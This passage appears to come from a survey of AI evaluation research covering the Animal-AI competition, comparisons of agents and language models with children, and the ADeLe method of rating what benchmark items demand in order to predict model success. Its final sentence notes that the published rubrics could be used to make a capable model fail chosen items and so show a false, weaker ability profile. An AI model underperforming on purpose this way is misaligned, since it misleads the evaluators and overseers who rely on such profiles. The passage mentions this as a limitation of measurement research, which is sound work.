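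Crosby and colleagues also plotted each entry's average score against how much its scores varied between categories. Of two agents with the same average, the one with less variation is more general. This plot shows consistency across categories, whereas the metric in the previous section measures consistency across levels of difficulty. Only Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, fell on the general side of the plot's dividing line. Their scores were consistent but low, since even the best agents solved hardly any tool-use tasks.

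### A comparison with children

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game. They compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's agents. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%.

Children and agents did not differ significantly on the two easiest levels, food retrieval and simple preferences. Children did better on the other eight. Based on the effect sizes, a randomly chosen child would outscore a randomly chosen agent about 97% of the time on the level with static obstacles and about 95% of the time on object permanence. The agents Trrrrr and ironbar each scored higher overall than about 22% of the children.

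The conditions were not equal for children and agents. Children had twice as long for each task, because five adults in a pilot study could not solve several tasks in the time the agents had. Children could also learn from one task to the next, and they played at home, where a parent might have helped. But the agents received their speed as numbers, while children had to read it off the screen.

The researchers also excluded children and agents that did badly on the four easiest tasks. This removed 7 of 59 children but 24 of the 54 agents with complete data, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The children's lead over these agents is therefore credible, but its measured size is unreliable. Voudouris and colleagues note that they did not know how the agents had been trained, so the result may not hold for deep reinforcement learning in general.

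Age made no significant difference in the main analysis, but children who often played joystick-controlled games tended to fall into a different performance group from the rest. The game may therefore have measured gaming experience as well as reasoning.

### Later agents and language models

A later version of the environment has buttons, food dispensers and an option to hold the agent still while it watches events. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) used it to train two algorithms, PPO and the newer Dreamer-v3, for 25 million steps each. The training included one variant of every task in the testbed, an advantage no team had in 2019. Even so, Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th in the competition, two places above a simple hand-coded agent. PPO would have come 61st of 64, one place below an agent that moved at random.

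Trrrrr and ironbar also used versions of PPO, and Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps on a curriculum its developer had designed. An Animal-AI score therefore reflects both an algorithm and its training, and a low score is weak evidence about what the algorithm could learn. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested the same two algorithms on three object-permanence tasks and a range of control tasks. The algorithms' results were also mixed, while children did well on all the tasks.

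Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024), in *Articulated Animal AI*, replaced the agent's spherical body with a four-legged one and randomised the tests to make layouts harder to memorise. They reported no results from any agent.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the children's 40 tasks to three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models, which had no special training for the arena, wrote short scripts of commands such as "Turn(90)" and received a new picture after each script. They passed some tasks on the first two levels and only a few on later levels. Children did better on every level, and no model beat the top ten competition entries on any of them. Showing the models a worked example of a solved task made no notable difference.

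Difficulty controlling the agent explains some of these failures. A model that turned 180 degrees in one command would not see food 90 degrees to its right, and models often aimed slightly off and missed the food. The models could write at most 30 scripts per task, while children had only a time limit. Mecattaf and colleagues accept that, on some tasks, controlling the agent may have been harder than the reasoning. All three models date from 2024, so these scores are now of historical interest.

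### Newer models on related tests

In 2025, *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* concluded "Not yet", because leading models performed near chance on a number of classic animal tests. By April 2026 results had improved, at least for tests in text form. In *CheeseBench*, Bugaud (2026) converted nine rodent experiments into maps made of text characters and told the models only to maximise reward. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 38.0% for random choices and about 78.9% for rodents. It solved the radial maze every time, while the best of six smaller open models solved it in 10% of trials.

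This is real progress, but it does not show that the model has a rat's spatial memory. The rodent figure is an estimate from published experiments with different procedures, and each model's score uses the best of three ways of drawing each map. In the original water maze, a rat has to remember where an invisible platform is. The text version marks the platform with a symbol, and a simple path-finding program that reads the map reaches it every time. A model can therefore succeed without the skill under study, which breaks the second design principle. One open model's score also ranged from 20% to 57% depending on the interface settings.

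Current models do much worse when they have to control a body. In *WorldLeague*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) gave 13 AI systems simulated robot tasks, such as finding a hidden object or delivering whichever object had changed since an earlier look. Claude Fable 5.2 did best and completed 13 of 60. They also asked the language models questions about each scene and what had happened in it. In 71.8% of the runs where a model answered every question correctly, it had made no measurable progress towards the physical goal.

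### From passing a test to having an ability

In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule, now called Morgan's canon, that an action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. The Olympics baseline applies this rule, since steering by colour is enough to explain any score the baseline can reach.

Scores above the baseline can also come from shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to lead to success in training but have nothing to do with the ability. In their comparison with children, Voudouris and colleagues found several signs of them:

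- The agents' scores on a simple food-finding task changed significantly when the arena had unusual colours.
- Trrrrr got around a fence when the food was inside its V shape, but not when the agent and the food swapped places.
- Ironbar passed one delayed-gratification task and failed another, while Trrrrr did the opposite.
- Both agents drove into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food behind it.

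An agent with the general ability should cope with such changes, but some of them may make the task harder. For example, an agent that starts inside the V has to move away from the food before it can go around the fence. Voudouris and colleagues warn that tasks that look equally difficult to people may not be equally difficult for an AI.

Morgan's canon is also less decisive for machines than it seems. It favours explanations based on learned associations, but a trained network could contain thousands of them. By the program-length measure in the previous section, a list of thousands of special cases can be more complex than one general rule. Psychologists also disagree about whether the contrast between "association" and "cognition" is useful.

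Concluding from a failed test that an ability is missing is just as risky. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of exaggerating human abilities and then holding other minds to that standard. Children do not reliably think of bending a wire into a hook, a celebrated feat in crows, until they are 8 to 10, although the task seems easy for people. Adults sometimes avoid a trap on top of a tube, although they know that things do not fall up into it.

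Testing children was partly a safeguard against treating failure on a task as proof that an agent lacks an ability. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so human players could solve all of them. But the average child failed the two tasks that involved pulling food closer with a hook, even though human infants can solve a physical version at about 42 weeks. In the game, players cannot grasp the hook, and it is too large to see all at once. A nine-year-old's failure on these tasks is not good evidence that the child lacks an ability infants have, and an agent's failure should be interpreted with the same caution.

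Current models may fail these tests because of poor vision. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that multimodal models struggle with basic visual tasks that children aged 3 to 12 can solve, such as tracking and telling shapes apart. If a model loses sight of a ball because it cannot follow moving objects, the failure does not show that it lacks object permanence.

A machine that scores at human level may not solve a task the way people do. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four multimodal models take psychology experiments in a web browser. They found that completing an experiment did not guarantee reproducing the patterns typical of human participants. In 2019, Shevlin and Halina urged AI researchers to be careful with rich psychological terms such as "theory of mind". "Passed 80% of the object-permanence tests" is a safer description than "understands that objects persist",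 at least until the agent has passed varied tests that rule out the known shortcuts.

One way to check such inferences is to try them on agents whose abilities are already known. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, created 30 synthetic agents for this purpose. "Fraudsters" behave as if they had object permanence but lack it, while "Achilles heel" agents have it but are weak in some other respect, such as steering. A pass rate alone could easily rank a fraudster above an Achilles heel agent, so the researchers used a statistical model that also accounts for each task's demands.

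## Predicting success from abilities and task demands

RECOG-AI, a project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) that ran from 2021 to 2023, aimed to improve how researchers measure the abilities of AI systems. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it. According to CFI's *RECOG-AI* page, the researchers planned to start from a psychological ability such as object permanence, translate it into a skill such as finding a hidden reward, and then design tests of that skill. Each test would come in several versions with different surface features.

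### Inferring abilities from patterns of failure

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden and colleagues used a statistical model called a measurement layout. It is a network of probabilities that links an agent's unknown abilities and a test's features to the chance of success. The calculation begins with a range of possible values for each ability. After every result, it gives more weight to the values that made that result likely.

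Suppose an agent fails to reach a ball that has rolled behind a wall, and it is equally likely that the agent lost track of the ball or that it steers badly. The agent then gets around the same wall when the ball stays in view. If an agent that loses track of hidden objects would manage this 80% of the time, and one that steers badly only 10%, the first explanation is now eight times as likely as the second, with a probability of about 89%. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation. It works only because the two tests make different demands, so pooling the scores would lose the evidence.

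The drawback is that this approach requires a lot of expert work. Experts have to decide which abilities each test involves and how they combine, for instance whether a good memory can make up for poor steering, and then record the relevant features of every item. The designers of an Animal-AI arena already know some of these features, such as where the walls are, but a benchmark of several thousand exam questions usually comes with no record of what each question requires.

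### How ADeLe works

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the items, a method they call ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Several members of the Kinds of Intelligence project worked on it, including Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and Burden. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Nature* in April under the same title, adding further checks and a long analysis of reasoning benchmarks.

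The method starts with 18 rubrics. Each describes a kind of demand at levels from 0 (none) to 5+, with three example items per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover features that can make an item harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item has appeared in textbooks or online, and volume depends on how long a competent person would need to complete the item. A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that someone guessing gets the item wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

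For example, in the Sally-Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the subject has to say where Sally will look for it. This item might have a demand level of 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. For each rating, it received one rubric and one item, reasoned step by step and chose a level. This produced 289,944 ratings.

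To measure a model's abilities, the researchers run it on all the items and plot its success rate against the demand level on each of the 18 scales. Most items make several demands, so a model might fail a level-2 logic item because it also requires level-5 chemistry. So for each point they plot, the researchers keep only items on which no other demand is higher. They then fit a smooth falling curve to the points and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

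Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison of abilities and demands with a system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The system has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but it is predicted to fail because the item requires level 4 of the second and the system has only level 2. If someone rewrote the item so that the second demand fell to 1, the prediction would change to success.

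### An ability that survives a harder test

The other example uses real data from Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta. It correctly answered 62% of the items where knowledge of natural science is the leading demand, and its ability was 4.3. Repeating each of the 699 level-5 items 500 times would lower the model's accuracy to below 40%. But its success rate at level 5 would stay the same, so the curve would not move and its ability would still be 4.3.

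Plotting success level by level keeps the estimate from changing when the number of items at each level changes, but other changes to the items can still affect it. For example, new level-5 items with more secondary demands could well produce a different success rate at that level. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, because of how they select items, their curves depend on how the demands are correlated in the battery.

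Estimates for the strongest models are also less certain. The scale ends at 5+, but some abilities are estimated above 5. To extend the curve that far, the researchers assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give this point half the total weight in the fit. If a model still solves most of the level-5 items, its estimated ability depends heavily on that assumption.

### A language model as the rater

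Because GPT-4o may rate items badly, five people also rated a sample of items as a check. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good. They then settled their differences through the Delphi method, a structured way of reaching consensus. GPT-4o agreed with their consensus about as well as they had agreed with one another, with an average of 0.86 and a range from 0.75 for knowledge of applied science to 0.94 for knowledge of natural science and for verbal expression.

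In 900 cases rated by the panel, GPT-4o sometimes chose a level two or more above the consensus, but never two or more below it. For a question about the results of fertilisation, for example, the panel rated the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4.

GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and its success was the easiest to predict. This could have been an artefact if GPT-4o rated tasks as easy when it could solve them itself. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model. Its agreement with the panel was 0.83, predictions were almost as good as before, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. This largely answers the objection about self-rating, but language models trained on similar text could still share mistakes, and the only safeguard against that is a fairly small human sample.

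### What benchmarks turned out to measure

A good test of an ability has items at many levels of that ability and makes few other demands. Many of the 20 benchmarks do not meet both conditions. A set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on almost every other scale. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they cannot measure much improvement.

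The *Nature* version applies the rubrics to further benchmarks to examine the dispute over whether language models can reason. The small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is close to perfect on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. On OlymMATH, which contains olympiad problems, it scores 61.8% on the easier half and 13.3% on the harder half. Someone could cite these results to show either that the model reasons or that it does not. The ratings explain the difference in scores, because GSM8K's reasoning demands are low, while OlymMATH's are mostly around 3 in the easier half and 4 in the harder one. The model's success drops most steeply around its own ability level, so a modest increase in demand can produce a large fall in the score.

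GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, has its highest demands in knowledge, although developers often report scores on it as evidence of reasoning. Its reasoning demands centre on level 3, and the harder Diamond subset has a slightly smaller share of items at reasoning level 4 than the full set.

Zhou and colleagues also reinterpret a much-discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested models on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs, and found that success collapsed once the puzzles were large enough. On the ADeLe scales, larger puzzles mainly raise volume, while the reasoning demands stay between about 2 and 4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the collapse is an ordinary decline with length and does not show an inability to reason. This conclusion depends partly on how reasoning is defined. Someone who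 thinks that keeping a long chain of steps free of errors is part of reasoning could accept all the ratings and still reject the conclusion.

### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

The study covers 15 models, all from early 2025 or before:

- six from OpenAI: Babbage-002, Davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1
- five Llama models from Meta, with 1, 3, 11, 90 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network)
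- four Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1

How much a model knew depended mostly on its size. The models that write out intermediate steps (o1, o1-mini and the four Qwen models) were clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction and picking out relevant information. This helped the largest Qwen model answer 74.8% of the whole battery correctly, compared with 68.3% for Llama-3.1-405B, which is more than twelve times its size. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

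The reasoning models also did better at modelling other minds, which surprised the researchers. That finding is less certain because only about 300 items had this as their leading demand. At the top level, the 95% confidence interval for a model's success rate was on average 17 percentage points wide, compared with about 2 points for natural science. The comparison was also not a controlled experiment, because the three families differ in training data and methods as well as in whether they reason step by step.

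### Predicting success on new tasks

For each model, the researchers trained an assessor, which estimates the model's chance of success on an item from the item's 19 ratings. The assessor is a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. The researchers tested it on unseen items from familiar tasks, on unseen tasks, and on unseen benchmarks.

The table shows AUROC, the probability that the assessor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to a randomly chosen item it failed. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily.

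| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The question's text, read by a Llama model trained for the purpose | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| The question's text, as averaged word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
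| One overall difficulty rating by GPT-4o | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The random forest using the full set of ratings matches the trained Llama model on familiar tasks and does better on unfamiliar ones. Its probabilities are also more reliable, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the Llama model. Training the random forest took four seconds per model on an ordinary processor, while the Llama model took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

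For the last row of the table, a more demanding comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. That single rating provides about four-fifths of the full method's improvement over guesswork on new benchmarks, and six ratings do almost as well there as all 19. Because the 18 separate scales improve prediction only modestly, the stronger argument for them is that they help to explain failures. Zhou and colleagues add that the most useful ratings vary between model families. Knowledge of natural science, for example, was the fourth most useful for the Qwen models but was not in the top ten for the other two families.

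Predictions on new benchmarks were worse for some of the strongest models (a score of 0.710 for o1, compared with 0.826 for GPT-4o). Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items. Microsoft's announcement of the *Nature* paper, *ADeLe*, gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88%. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions.

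### Predicting from the ability profile alone

The random forest learns from the ratings and the model's past results, and never uses the ability profile. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that predicts success directly from abilities and demands:

S = [ (1/19) · ( Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^r + g^r ) ]^(1/r)

- S is the predicted chance of success.
- aᵢ is the model's ability on scale i, and dᵢ is the item's demand on that scale.
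- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a chance of success, which is 50% when ability equals demand.
- g is the chance of guessing correctly.
- r controls how much the lowest values count. As r approaches 0, S becomes the geometric mean, and strongly negative values of r bring it close to the minimum.

The best of the three settings tested, r = 0.25, scored 0.757 across the battery, and its probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points. The formula needs no training, and its score is well above guessing but clearly below the random forest's 0.838.

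The example with four abilities suggests one reason. The differences between ability and demand are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which give chances of success of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Ignoring guessing, their geometric mean is 52%, and setting r = 0.25 gives 57%. If one missing ability were enough for failure, as the simple account of why a model fails holds, the chance would be near the lowest value, 12%. The formula that predicts best instead lets strengths partly make up for the weakness, and with 18 scales a single shortfall would count for even less.

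### Extracting factors from many models

Other studies have inferred language models' abilities from the data instead of naming them in advance. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, applied factor analysis to the benchmark scores of a group of models. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac used the same method and found a single general factor. Zhou and colleagues think the results most likely differ because the two studies sampled different models. Such factors depend on the whole group of models tested, so adding new models can change the results for old ones, whereas an ADeLe profile uses only one model's answers.

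Factor analysis also works with average scores, so it cannot predict success on a particular new item. Item response theory, the standard method in educational testing, estimates the difficulty of single items, but it needs results from people or models that have already taken them. In its usual form, it therefore cannot estimate the difficulty of an untried item.

Factor analysis can show which abilities rise and fall together in language models, whereas ADeLe's scales were chosen in advance. In the ADeLe battery, the demand for abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two other demands, so these abilities are hard to tell apart with the current items.

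### Scales made by and for humans

The list grew out of a taxonomy of 14 abilities in Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The taxonomy draws on research on animals and AI as well as on human intelligence tests, but its abilities were chosen to be meaningful to people. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell warns in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that human tests often rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems, which may succeed through memorisation or shortcuts. ADeLe's atypicality scale partly addresses this by separating familiar items from unusual ones. Good predictions also show that the scales measure something real about these models.

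The levels are also defined by human performance. An item belongs at level *l* if a random group of 10^*l* people would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one who could solve it. Roughly a quarter of people could therefore solve a level-1 item (a group of 10), but only about 3 in 1,000 could solve a level-3 item (a group of 1,000). The raters judge this from descriptions and examples, without counting how many people pass. Defining levels this way keeps the scale's meaning fixed when new AI models appear, but the scale then measures how rare a skill is among humans, whereas Levin's Kt measures difficulty by the length of a computer's search.

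A level of 3 may therefore represent a different amount of difficulty for another kind of mind. For example, multiplying two long numbers is slow for a person and trivial for a calculator. Researchers can partly test for this by checking whether a system's success falls as the level rises. Averaged over the 15 models, success falls on 17 of the 18 scales. The exception is spatial reasoning. Among items where it was the leading demand, the models did no worse on those with higher ratings. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, which contain few such items. Even when a system's success does fall, this only shows that the levels are in the right order for that system, not that the steps between them are equal.

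Version 1.0 covers only text, so it has no scales for navigation, vision or hearing, the areas where Animal-AI is strongest. Zhou and colleagues propose adding scales for images, robotics and propensities. Propensities are tendencies to behave in certain ways; they matter for safety, and a higher level would not always be better. Zhou and colleagues would also extend the existing scales by giving every item now at 5+ a second rating from 5 to 10+, because o1 already answered 84.3% of the battery correctly, which leaves little room to measure stronger models. Microsoft's announcement mentions GPT-5 as another reasoning model with measurable gains, but includes no ability profile for it.

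The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), Microsoft Research and a Princeton centre started a shared platform for this work, which CFI's *ADeLe v1.0* page describes as a collaborative community. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who wanted a capable model to look weak could use the published rubrics to choose which items it should fail, and so produce a believable but false profile.
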